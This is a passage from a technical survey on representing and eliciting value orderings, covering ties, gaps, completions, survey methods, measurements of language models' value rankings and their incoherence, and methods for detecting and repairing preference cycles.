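| Completion | Safety compared with freedom | Safety compared with equality |
|---|---|---|
| safety ≻ freedom ≻ equality | more important | more important |
| safety ~ freedom, and both ≻ equality | equally important | more important |
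| freedom ≻ safety ≻ equality | less important | more important |
| freedom ≻ safety ~ equality | less important | equally important |
| freedom ≻ equality ≻ safety | less important | less important |

The only comparison that holds in all five completions is that freedom matters more than equality, which is the one judgement the regulator made. A method that accepts only what holds in every completion therefore adds no comparisons. The method also fits Sen's rule, since an item is maximal in a partial order exactly when it is in the top tier of at least one completion. Here the maximal items are freedom and safety.

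The five completions do agree that safety is either more important than equality or less important than freedom. If the regulator doesn't know where safety belongs, one of the completions is correct, so this statement is true. But if safety is incomparable with both of the other values, the statement is false, and so is every completion. The method can still guide choices in that case, but its user should not treat the completions as rankings that might be correct.

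Value-based argumentation uses a version of this method. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) defines an audience as a partial ordering of values, and a specific audience as a total ordering. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it is acceptable whatever the order of the values. Kaci and van der Torre observe in *Preference-based argumentation* (2008) that he does not consider values that are tied or incomparable. Only three of the five completions in the table are total orders, so checking only total orders would miss the other two.

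Checking only total orders can miss some of the best choices, because total orders don't allow ties. In the airport example from Serramia Amoros's thesis, the two compromises between the permissive and the restrictive pair of norms are among the best choices only if free movement and safety tie.

The same example shows how a gap differs from a tie. Suppose one of the compromises also makes passengers slightly more comfortable, and comfort ranks below both free movement and safety. If free movement and safety tie, the improved compromise becomes the single best choice. If the regulator has left them unordered, only the other compromise is ruled out. The permissive and restrictive pairs both remain possible, because each is still best when the value it favors comes first.

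### Two rules for choosing one completion

Some programs need a single ranking. Kaci and van der Torre describe two standard rules for producing one, which they apply to arguments that promote values. The rule they call optimistic places each item as high as the stated preferences allow, and the one they call pessimistic places each item as low as they allow.

Applied directly to values, the high rule puts every value that no other value outranks in the top tier. It then removes those values and repeats the step to form the next tier. The low rule works upwards from the bottom, starting with every value that outranks no other. Any values that the regulator has declared tied move together. Writing a for freedom, b for equality and c for safety, the rules give

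high: {a, c} ≻ {b},

low: {a} ≻ {b, c}.

Further judgements narrow the difference between the rules. If the regulator adds prosperity below equality and judges safety more important than prosperity, the low rule must move safety out of the bottom tier and put it level with equality. The high rule still puts safety level with freedom.

Neither rule is consistently more cautious than the other, as Kaci and van der Torre show with three arguments that each promote a different value. If the arguments for safety and equality attack each other, the safety argument wins under the high rule, so it stands along with the freedom argument. Under the low rule, the safety and equality arguments defeat each other, and only the freedom argument stands. If the arguments for safety and freedom attack each other instead, they defeat each other under the high rule, which then accepts only the equality argument,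 even though it ranks equality lowest. The low rule accepts the arguments for freedom and equality.

These rules partly answer Serramia Amoros's objection that partial orders force a method to make arbitrary assumptions. Unlike the random gap-filling used in 2018, each rule produces the same ranking every time, treats all values alike and preserves every strict preference that the regulator stated. A regulator can also choose a rule before knowing which policy it will favour. The high rule is more suitable if overlooking an important value would be the worse mistake. The low rule suits a regulator who wants a value to rank high only if explicit comparisons put it there.

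The choice of rule is still an assumption, and it can have odd effects. Under the high rule, a value added to the list without any comparisons goes into the top tier. Both rules also turn missing comparisons into ties, so a small improvement can decide a choice that the regulator would still find impossible. The fixed formula of 2023 makes the same assumption as the low rule in the three-value example, where both tie safety with equality.

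Keeping only the conclusions that both rules share does not remove the problem, because both make freedom at least as important as safety, and safety at least as important as equality, although the regulator said neither. A check of the example has to include the completions in which safety comes first and those in which it comes last. Checking every completion is often practical. When one value is unrelated to nine others that form a strict line, there are only 19 completions, because the value can tie with any of the nine or take any of the ten places before, between or after them.

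Serramia Amoros's objection therefore applies to methods that need a single ranking, but not to partial orders themselves. A method can avoid the arbitrary assumption by leaving the values unordered, but its answers are then less decisive. In the three-value example, a total order gives a strict preference for all three pairs, each of the two rules gives one for two pairs, and the five completions agree on one for only one pair. When a decision depends on either of the other pairs, the method can only return a list of acceptable options, and the regulator still has to choose among them.

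## Obtaining a ranking from people's answers and from choices

A builder who needs someone's value system can ask them about their values or infer the ordering from their choices. In a survey, the form of the question determines whether the answers can contain ties, gaps and cycles. Inference from choices also depends heavily on assumptions about which values each choice serves.

### Ways of asking

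Rokeach gave respondents two lists of 18 values each and asked them to rank each list by importance. One list contained end states, such as freedom and equality, and the other contained ways of acting, such as being honest. Each ranking is a total order, so it has no ties, gaps or cycles, even if the respondent's own views have them. Ranking one list orders 153 pairs of values, far more than most people would consider one by one. Another 324 pairs remain unranked because respondents aren't asked to compare end states with ways of acting.

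Tzeng and Dignum (2025) point out in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that Schwartz worked from ratings of importance. Respondents score each value separately, and the scores give a ranking. Scores can tie but can't form a cycle, and a gap appears only if someone skips a question. Ten values rated on a seven-point scale produce at least three tied pairs, even if the respondent considers no two values equally important. Schwartz's questionnaires reduce ties by asking several questions about each value and averaging the answers, but the order of two values may then depend on a one-point difference in a single answer. Ratings also let people avoid trade-offs, for instance by calling all ten values very important.

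A Q-sort lies between ordering and rating. Respondents sort statements into columns from least to most important, and the researcher fixes in advance how many statements go in each column. Statements in the same column tie, so this also fixes the number of ties. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) uses Q-sorts to compare people with language models because both must set priorities under the same constraints.

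In a paired comparison, the respondent sees two values at a time and says which matters more. This is the only one of these methods that can record every kind of judgement, if the possible answers include "equally important" and "I can't compare them". It is also the most laborious, since ten values require 45 questions. Cycles can appear because nothing forces the answers to be consistent. If a respondent has to pick a winner in each of the three pairs among freedom, safety and equality, two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular, so random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

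Best-worst choice needs fewer questions. The respondent sees a small set of values and picks the most and the least important. With four values, this settles five of the six pairs and leaves only the middle two uncompared. Answers about later sets may settle that pair, but they may also contradict earlier answers and create a cycle.

| Method | Ties | Gaps | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a full list | No | No | No |
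| Rating each value | Yes | Only if the respondent skips a value | No |
| Q-sort | Yes, in numbers the researcher fixes | No | No |
| Paired comparison | If "equal" is a possible answer | If "can't compare" is a possible answer, or the survey omits pairs | Yes |
| Best-worst choice | No | Yes, until another set settles the pair | Yes, between sets |

Ordering and rating therefore provide no evidence that people's values are free of cycles. A builder who wants to keep a partial order of genuine judgements and fill its gaps separately needs paired comparisons with both extra answers, at least for the values likely to conflict.

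### Choices and written reasons in a Dutch consultation

Critics say that value questionnaires are incomplete and ignore context. In response, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, look at people's choices in a particular context. Because choices are ambiguous, the researchers also use the reasons people give. For example, someone who installs solar panels may care about sustainability, saving money, both or neither.

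Liscio and colleagues use data from an online consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, in which 1,376 people took part in April and May 2020. Each participant divided 100 points among six policy options, such as having the municipality take the lead or leaving the matter to residents. Participants could also explain in writing why they gave an option points, and 876 of them wrote 3,229 explanations. Four annotators identified the values in these explanations, and Liscio and colleagues kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

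To infer a ranking from the points, the researchers first decide which values are relevant to each option, counting a value as relevant if at least 20 explanations of that option mention it. A value's score for a person is the total number of points that person gave to the options it is relevant to, and the person's values are ranked by score. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options, so it scores 100 for everyone and always ranks first, alone or tied. Points alone therefore cannot identify a citizen who cares little about cost.

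When someone's choices and stated reasons disagree, Liscio and colleagues give precedence to the reasons. They rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that to value something is partly to treat it as a reason when deliberating. If a value influenced a choice, it should therefore appear in the person's explanation of it.

Suppose someone gives 60 points to leaving the matter to inhabitants, to which all five values are relevant, and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places, to which only cost-effectiveness and nature are relevant. Cost-effectiveness and nature each score 100, and the other three values each score 60. If the person explains only the first choice, and mentions only self-determination, the method infers that cost-effectiveness and nature were not relevant to that choice. Each loses 60 points and falls to 40. A final step breaks ties in favour of values the person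 mentioned, so self-determination comes first, leadership and cooperation tie for second, and cost-effectiveness and nature tie for last.

The example also shows a weakness in the rule. Leadership and cooperation overtake nature even though the person mentioned none of the three. The rule removes only values that ranked above the one mentioned, so lower-ranked values may keep points they shouldn't have.

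Two evaluators who were familiar with the consultation read participants' points and explanations, and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them. Both judged the same 269 comparisons and agreed on only 122, or 45%. On those 122, the method that combines choices with reasons matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as the method that uses only points. The method that uses only the written reasons did about as well as the combined one.

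Written reasons therefore seem to be better evidence of people's values than the way they distribute points. But the evaluators read the same explanations that the method used, so their agreement with its ranking doesn't prove that the ranking is right. Liscio and colleagues say that the most effective check would be to ask the participants themselves.

They also tested a rule for deciding whose explanations to clarify first, which chose the people whose points implied a ranking most different from the one their reasons implied. It did no better than choosing people at random. The rule tended to select people who had written little, because a ranking based on mentions treats all unmentioned values as tied, even though their order is unknown.

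Liscio and colleagues concede that a person may find some values incomparable, but as an initial step they require every pair to be comparable because partial orders are hard to aggregate fairly. For later work, they suggest recording a separate comparison for each pair of values, which would allow cycles. Allowing missing comparisons would probably be at least as useful, since the evaluators left 281 comparisons unanswered.

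### Learning weights from train journeys

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* also starts from choices, but its value system is a ranking of the alternatives, which in the experiment are train routes. In the data, 388 travellers in Switzerland each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort guided the choices, and trained a program to find weights for these three values that would predict each traveller's choices.

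A single set of weights for all travellers, with almost all the weight on comfort, predicted 80.7% of choices. Dividing the travellers into three groups, each with its own weights, raised the figure to 84.5%. On average over ten runs, about 262 travellers belonged to a group with 92% of its weight on comfort, 88 to a group with 70% on time, and 38 to a group with 89% on cost. The program had no information about why people were travelling, yet business trips were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shopping trips were nearly twice as common in the cost group. This is some evidence that the groups reflect real differences in priorities.

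The weight on comfort is harder to interpret. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28% of cases where neither route met both criteria, they let the program decide which was more comfortable. They suggest that this may have let the program fit the choices better. If so, part of the weight on comfort reflects the program's definition of comfort.

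The weights also do not necessarily reveal a ranking of the values. Suppose a traveller will pay one franc to save two minutes. If a program measures cost in francs and time in minutes, it needs weights of 2/3 for cost and 1/3 for time. If it measures cost in centimes, the weights become about 0.02 for cost and 0.98 for time. Both sets of weights rank every route identically, so they represent the same value system under this definition, but they order cost and time differently. A builder who wants to derive an ordering ⟨V, ⪰⟩ from the weights would first have to justify a common scale.

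*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* tested a related method on simulated agents whose weights the researchers had chosen. In a firefighting simulation with 15 agents and five different sets of weights, the method predicted 96.8% of new comparisons and usually found four groups. In a driving simulation with 28 agents and 14 sets of weights, it predicted 90.8% but found only four to six groups. The method can therefore be highly accurate and still miss most of the differences between people's priorities. It balances accuracy against keeping the groups distinct, which favours fewer groups.

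### Language models as respondents

Researchers can give a language model thousands of paired comparisons and repeat them in different words, which is rarely practical with people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random answers.

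The evidence that the models' preferences are total is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy for totality and find that larger models choose more consistently between the same two outcomes. But a respondent who considers two outcomes equally good has compared them and would still appear indecisive. A forced choice also prevents a model from declining to compare. The experiment therefore can't show whether an indecisive model ranks two outcomes equally or doesn't rank them against each other at all.

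Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility to each outcome and checked whether superficial changes to the prompt affected it. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, rephrased questions, typing errors and different labels for the options. Inserting long passages of unrelated software text also made little difference.

These experiments rank outcomes, whereas Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, rank 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and care, drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each and to label the values supporting each action. In one dilemma, an AI system learns that another AI is exaggerating the results of a medicine that terminally ill children depend on. If the tested model reports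 the truth, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection.

Privacy ranked first or second for all the leading models Chiu and colleagues tested, while creativity, adaptability and learning ranked near the bottom. The rank of care varied more, from the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 to tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values was more important, using every pair and five wordings. The resulting rankings were very different from those based on dilemmas. The correlation between the two was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas. The rankings from dilemmas were also more stable. Claude's consistency score was 0.762 across five settings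 of the dilemmas and 0.550 across the five wordings of the direct question. GPT-4o's scores were 0.692 and 0.629.

These results suggest that dilemmas predict what a model will do better than direct questions do, but dilemmas isolate individual values less cleanly. Several values may support the same action, so another value may have decided a choice that counts as a win for truthfulness.

### How scores turn cycles into rankings

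Chiu and colleagues calculate their rankings with Elo ratings, a method best known from chess. Each win raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, with larger changes after unexpected results. The difference between two values' ratings gives the predicted chance that one value will beat the other. Because the ratings are numbers, they always produce a ranking, even if the underlying choices are circular.

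Suppose a model faces ten dilemmas for each pair among freedom, safety and equality. Freedom beats safety nine times, safety beats equality eight times, and equality beats freedom six times, so the majority choices form a cycle. The best-fitting ratings, on a scale centred on 1500, are about 1572 for freedom, 1476 for safety and 1452 for equality.

| Pair | Observed wins for the first value | Wins predicted by the ratings |
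|---|---|---|
| freedom against safety | 90% | 63% |
| safety against equality | 80% | 53% |
| freedom against equality | 40% | 67% |

The ranking puts freedom above equality even though equality usually won in direct comparisons between the two. Freedom's many wins against safety raise its rating enough to outweigh those losses. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) scores each value by its average win rate against the others, which has the same effect. In the example, freedom would score 65%, safety 45% and equality 40%.

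Chiu and colleagues describe the priorities they obtain as self-consistent, but any list of scores gives a consistent ordering. Testing whether a model has a transitive ordering requires examining the individual comparisons before fitting scores to them. The same problem applies to the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fit, so their separate count of cycles is important.

Scores also tend to eliminate ties. *STONIC* (2026), which measures Schwartz's ten values in language models, ranks benevolence first and security second in one of its tests, with scores of 0.1507 and 0.1475. Without an estimate of the error in each score, a difference this small is a poor reason to treat benevolence as strictly more important than security.

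### Whether a model has a single ordering

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) challenges the finding that capable models have coherent preferences. Its method resembles the small-improvement argument. The researchers took 100 statements from the study by Mazeika and colleagues and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most desirable. They had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model chooses A over B, it should also choose an improved A over B. If it instead chooses B over the improved A, but prefers the improved A to A, its preferences form a cycle.

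Only 41.3% of the series showed no fall in the standard GPT-5.4 model's preference as the statement improved. Letting the model reason before answering raised this to 58.6%. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, with 54.1% without reasoning and 74.3% with it, so coherence did not simply increase with size.

This doesn't directly contradict the cycle rate below 1% that Mazeika and colleagues found. A series fails Ajayi and colleagues' test if the preference falls at any of six steps, however slightly. The versions of a statement in their test are also harder to compare because they differ less than, for example, a kayak and a fall in global poverty. Together, the two studies suggest that models order very different outcomes fairly reliably, but similar ones much less reliably.

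Research on models that judge texts suggests the same. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) has models compare answers to questions and finds cycles in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) counts a pair as tied if swapping the order of the texts changes the verdict. Most violations of transitivity in its experiments are cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A does not tie with C. Differences too small to notice separately may add up to a noticeable one. A forced choice would record each of these ties as a strict preference, which could make indecision look like a cycle.

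Indecision does not explain all the inconsistencies in models' choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether models' choices could come from a single set of scores with random noise. If they could, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Seven models violated this condition more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

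Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model behaves as if it used different orderings on different occasions, each free of cycles. Their estimates for the car dilemmas range from one ordering for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, with 2.6 for human respondents. Several orderings often predicted new choices better than one. These orderings don't necessarily represent different sets of values, because describing OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two cities has more people also took nearly five, even though that question has only one correct ranking.

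A model's ranking may depend on the task it is performing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected 1.2 million choices from five models, asking the same questions on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as how interesting their culture is. For 77% of the combinations of country and trait, the country's rank differed significantly between at least two of these settings. Changing the task had a far larger effect than paraphrasing the question.

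In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes like those in Mazeika and colleagues' study. The broad order of different types of outcome stayed the same when the task changed, but the order within each type often did not. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues' rewording checks kept the task the same, so they don't show that a ranking would hold under a different task.

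*STONIC* finds similar instability in rankings of values. Across its four ways of measuring, self-direction ranges from first to fifth place, universalism from second to ninth, and conformity from first to ninth. The rankings from two of these methods correlate at only about 0.15, although the samples also differed in size. The ranking also depends on the set of dilemmas used. Security ranks first in the dilemmas written by Chiu and colleagues, while conformity and benevolence rank high in another set.

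Builders should therefore measure a model's value system with the kind of task the model will perform, and record that task alongside the ranking.

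## Finding cycles in value judgements and removing them

Paired comparisons can produce a set of judgements that fits no ranking. Someone may put freedom above safety, safety above equality and equality above freedom, and stand by each answer. Scores fitted to these judgements would hide the contradiction, so whoever builds the value system has to look for such cycles in the judgements themselves.

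### Testing the judgements

The judgements form a directed graph like the one in the 2018 model, with arrows pointing to less important values and plain lines joining tied values. The judgements fit a ranking if the builder can list the values so that every arrow points down and tied values share a line.

The builder first merges tied values into groups, including values that tie only through a third. If an arrow joins two values in the same group, the judgements contradict each other. Otherwise, the builder finds a group that no arrow points to, writes it next on the list, starting from the top, and deletes it along with its arrows. The builder repeats this step until no groups remain or every remaining group has an arrow pointing to it. If groups remain, they contain a cycle, because walking backwards along the arrows from any of them never reaches a dead end and must eventually return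 to a group already passed.

Merging tied values into one group reveals cycles that pass through a tie. Suppose a regulator says that freedom and safety tie, and that safety ≻ equality, equality ≻ prosperity and prosperity ≻ freedom. The arrows run from safety down to freedom and stop there, so a program that ignored the tie would find no cycle. Once freedom and safety form one group, the arrows lead from that group through equality and prosperity back to it.

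### Counting circular triads

A single cycle among dozens of judgements may be a slip, so it helps to measure how inconsistent the answers are as a whole. For judges who compare every pair and never declare a tie, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed in 1940 to count circular triads, sets of three values with a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to language models that decide who should get scarce housing help or emergency care first.

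Nobody has to inspect the triples one by one, because the number of comparisons each value wins is enough. In a transitive triple, one value beats the other two. A value with s wins is the winner of s(s − 1)/2 such triples, one for each pair of values it beats. In a circular triad each value wins once, so no value beats both of the others. With n values,

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2, summing over the values.

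The coefficient of consistence, written ζ, compares this number with the largest one possible:

ζ = 1 − (circular triads)/(maximum number of circular triads).

The maximum is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. A coefficient of 1 means the answers contain no cycles, and 0 means they are as circular as possible.

Suppose that freedom wins 4 comparisons, safety, equality and privacy win 2 each, and comfort wins none. Five values form 10 triples. Freedom wins 6 transitive triples, and safety, equality and privacy win 1 each, so 9 triples are transitive and the other is circular. Five values can have at most (125 − 5)/24 = 5 circular triples, so ζ = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

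The circular triad must consist of safety, equality and privacy, since freedom beats every other value and comfort beats none. A regulator who only needs to know the most important value can ignore this cycle. But wins of 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0 also give one circular triad and a coefficient of 0.8, and there the cycle involves the three leading values. A builder should therefore note which values the cycles contain as well as the coefficient.

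A coefficient of 0.8 is also weak evidence of an underlying order when there are only five values. Five values form 10 pairs, so there are 1,024 possible sets of answers, of which 240 contain at most one circular triad. Someone who answered at random would therefore score 0.8 or more 23% of the time, and 0.5 on average. With ten values, random answers average only 0.25, so a score of 0.8 would be much stronger evidence. R Documentation's *circular*, the manual page for a program that runs this test, warns that its standard approximation may be wrong for fewer than 8 items. With so few values, it is safer to count or simulate the random cases.

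The measure can also exaggerate a single mistake. If a respondent puts comfort above freedom but otherwise follows the order freedom, safety, equality, privacy, comfort, then freedom and comfort form a circular triad with each of the three values between them. ζ falls to 0.4, below the average for random answers. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objects that Kendall and Babington Smith justified counting triads only by its simplicity and convenience. He instead counts the fewest judgements that must be reversed to obtain a total order. That number is 1 in this example, which describes one wrong answer more fairly, but finding the number can take a lot of computation when there are many values.

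The original coefficient does not allow for ties or gaps. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, shows that four values can have at most two circular triads without ties, but with ties all four of their triples can be inconsistent. This happens, for example, if freedom ≻ safety, equality ≻ privacy and the other four pairs tie. Dividing by the old maximum of two would give a coefficient of 1 − 4/2 = −1, so Kułakowski works out a new maximum for judgements with ties.

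When some pairs are never compared, the judgements can contain a cycle but no circular triad. If a respondent says freedom ≻ safety ≻ equality ≻ privacy ≻ freedom and never compares freedom with equality or safety with privacy, no triple has all three comparisons. If the missing pairs are a random selection, Pokharel and colleagues can still estimate the coefficient from the complete triples. The list test is better for a builder who only wants to know whether a ranking exists, because it handles both ties and missing pairs.

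### Three bans on cycles

"No cycles" has several meanings, which differ in how they treat ties and pairs of values left unranked. Bossert and Suzumura (2009) compare the main versions in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*.

- Acyclicity forbids cycles made up entirely of strict preferences.
- Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, forbids any cycle that contains at least one strict preference, even if its other steps are ties.
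- Transitivity requires a ⪰ c whenever a ⪰ b and b ⪰ c.

Transitivity implies Suzumura consistency, which in turn implies acyclicity. The reverse implications fail, as these examples show.

| Judgements | Acyclic | Suzumura consistent | Transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b, b ≻ c, c ≻ a | No | No | No |
| a ~ b, b ~ c, a ≻ c | Yes | No | No |
| a ≻ b, b ≻ c, no comparison of a and c | Yes | Yes | No |
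| a ≻ b, b ≻ c, a ≻ c | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row contains only one strict preference, so it can't contain a cycle of strict preferences. But c ties with b, b ties with a, and a is more important than c, which is a cycle with one strict step. It also violates transitivity, since c ⪰ b and b ⪰ a should give c ⪰ a.

The third row is what a builder gets when someone has answered two questions but hasn't been asked to compare a and c. Nothing is wrong with these answers, but they aren't transitive until a ≻ c is added. Suzumura proved in 1976 that judgements have a completion exactly when they are consistent in his sense, so Suzumura consistency is the right test for raw answers, and the list test checks for it. The finished value system should then be transitive.

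When every pair of values has been compared, Suzumura consistency and transitivity are equivalent. Suppose a ⪰ b and b ⪰ c. If a ⪰ c did not hold, then c ≻ a would have to hold, creating a cycle with a strict preference, which Suzumura consistency rules out.

The 2023 paper by Serramia and colleagues mixes two of these bans. A footnote to its definition of a value system describes the excluded cycles as chains v₁ ⪰ … ⪰ vₖ ⪰ v₁ in which no neighbouring values tie. If v ⪰ w and the two don't tie, then v ≻ w, so the formula rules out only cycles of strict preference. The ranking the paper defines is transitive, which is a much stronger condition. If the footnote's formula were used to check a regulator's input, it would accept a ~ b, b ~ c, a ≻ c. The method would then need equal weights for a and b, equal weights for b and c, and a larger weight for a than for c, which is impossible.

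The 2018 model did not have this problem because Serramia and colleagues required tied values to have the same preference relations with all other values.

The choice of ban on cycles seems to matter less for some other purposes. In *On Some Weakened Forms of Transitivity in the Logic of Norms*, Parent finds that replacing transitivity with acyclicity or Suzumura consistency changes the logic of conditional obligations less than one might expect. But for a builder who needs tiers or weights, the choice of ban determines whether the method can run at all.

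### Why transitive ties are demanding

A person can easily give answers like a ~ b, b ~ c, a ≻ c without being confused. Luce (1956) points out in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* that transitive ties presuppose perfect discrimination between options. In his best-known example, quoted in Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010), someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Luce imagines 401 cups, the first with one cube and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so is indifferent between them. If ties were transitive, the 400 ties between neighbours would make the first cup tie with the last, which has five cubes.

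Luce's solution is a semiorder, in which a difference counts only if it exceeds a threshold. Each option x has a score u(x), and

x ≻ y when u(x) > u(y) + δ,

where δ is the smallest difference the person notices. If the coffee drinker notices only differences of more than half a cube, the first cup ties with each of the next 50 and beats the one after that. Strict preference is still transitive in a semiorder, but ties need not be. With δ = 0, the semiorder becomes a ranking.

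The same thing could happen with values. Suppose freedom, safety and equality have an importance of 10, 8 and 6 to someone who notices only differences greater than 3. They will say that freedom ties with safety and safety with equality, but that freedom matters more than equality. People probably judge the importance of values less finely than the sweetness of coffee, so this pattern is likely in surveys that offer "equally important" as an answer. It also accounts for most of the transitivity violations in the research described earlier on language models as judges of texts.

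Failing to notice a difference between two values is not the same as judging that they matter equally. If the builder records the two near-ties as gaps, the result is a partial order in which freedom ≻ equality and safety is unrelated to both. This order obeys all three bans, but recording the near-ties as gaps loses the information that safety is close to both other values. A semiorder keeps that information, but a method that works with tiers can't use one, because tiers require ties to be transitive.

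Even harmless-looking intransitive ties are risky to ignore, because they can combine into a strict cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives an example by George Schumm with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. To a buyer, box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, and their other balls are equally nice. Box 2 beats box 3 only on the green ball, and box 3 beats box 1 only on the blue one. The buyer therefore prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1.

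Within each colour, the judgements have the form a ~ b, b ~ c, a ≻ c. For example, the red ball in box 1 ties with the one in box 3, which ties with the one in box 2, yet the ball in box 1 is nicer than the one in box 2. The judgements within each colour are acyclic, but combining them produces a cycle among the boxes. If the buyer had a proper ranking for each colour, preferring a box that is better on one colour and no worse on the others could never produce a cycle.

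### Dropping a judgement

The simplest way to remove the cycle freedom ≻ safety ≻ equality ≻ freedom is to drop one of its three judgements. The other two then form a chain and, by transitivity, imply the reverse of the dropped judgement. The three choices give three rankings, each with a different value on top.

The three judgements alone give no reason to choose one of these rankings over the others. Each value beats one other and loses to one other, so a rule that treats the values alike can't single out one ranking. The builder needs further evidence, such as how confident the person is in each answer or how often they repeat it. In the earlier example, a model faced ten dilemmas for each pair of values. Freedom beat safety nine times, safety beat equality eight times, and equality beat freedom six times. The table shows how many of the 30 choices agree with each ranking.

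| Judgement dropped | Resulting ranking | Choices that agree |
|---|---|---|
| equality ≻ freedom | freedom ≻ safety ≻ equality | 21 |
| safety ≻ equality | equality ≻ freedom ≻ safety | 17 |
| freedom ≻ safety | safety ≻ equality ≻ freedom | 15 |

Dropping the weakest judgement is the best supported repair here. It gives the same ranking as the Elo ratings, but the builder can also say which judgement the ranking contradicts and that six of the ten relevant choices supported that judgement.

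A bad repair of this kind is often easy to spot. One sign is that the program gives a different ranking when someone enters the same answers in a different order. Another is that the ranking contradicts a judgement that belongs to no cycle. In the example with 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins, any sensible repair leaves freedom first and comfort last, because neither is in the cycle. Pokharel and colleagues make a related point about people whose place in a queue depends on such rankings. The more circular triads there are, the more each person's place depends on how the method happens to resolve them.

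### Tying the values

The builder can avoid favouring any value by declaring a tie between freedom, safety and equality, but this discards all three of the person's judgements, each of which put one value above another. With the weights that Serramia and colleagues used in 2023, a norm that fully promotes freedom would then score the same as one that fully promotes safety, even though the person put freedom above safety.

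Some programs make this repair without reporting it. Bossert and Suzumura define the transitive closure of a relation as the smallest transitive relation that contains it. A program can calculate it by adding a ⪰ c wherever a ⪰ b and b ⪰ c, which is a natural way to fill in missing answers. In the cycle, this adds safety ⪰ freedom, equality ⪰ safety and freedom ⪰ equality, which turns all three strict preferences into ties.

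The closure discards more judgements when the cycle contains more values. In the example with 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins, it ties safety, equality and privacy and keeps the other 7 of the 10 judgements. For the respondent who mistakenly put comfort above freedom, the arrows form a cycle through all five values, so the closure ties everything. Reversing the one mistaken answer would have kept the other nine. A large tier in a ranking derived from answers with few ties is therefore a reason to check for a mistaken answer.

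The person may also reject the ties, and the builder can check for this with the small-improvement test described earlier. A builder who keeps a partial order can instead leave the three values uncompared. This loses the same judgements but doesn't imply that the values matter equally.

### Asking again

A cycle may be a mistake. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders the data from Amos Tversky's 1969 study of intransitive preferences and from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concludes that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is lacking. This is partly because people's answers vary from one occasion to the next, so a cycle in their answers need not reflect a cycle in their preferences.

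Small error rates are enough to produce cycles. Suppose someone has a strict order of three values but answers each question wrongly 10% of the time, independently. Their answers will be circular if they get only the comparison between the top and bottom values wrong (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1%) or get only that comparison right (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%), for a total of 9%. With ten values and 120 triples, the same error rate would produce about 11 circular triads on average and a coefficient of about 0.73, even though the person's order contains no cycles.

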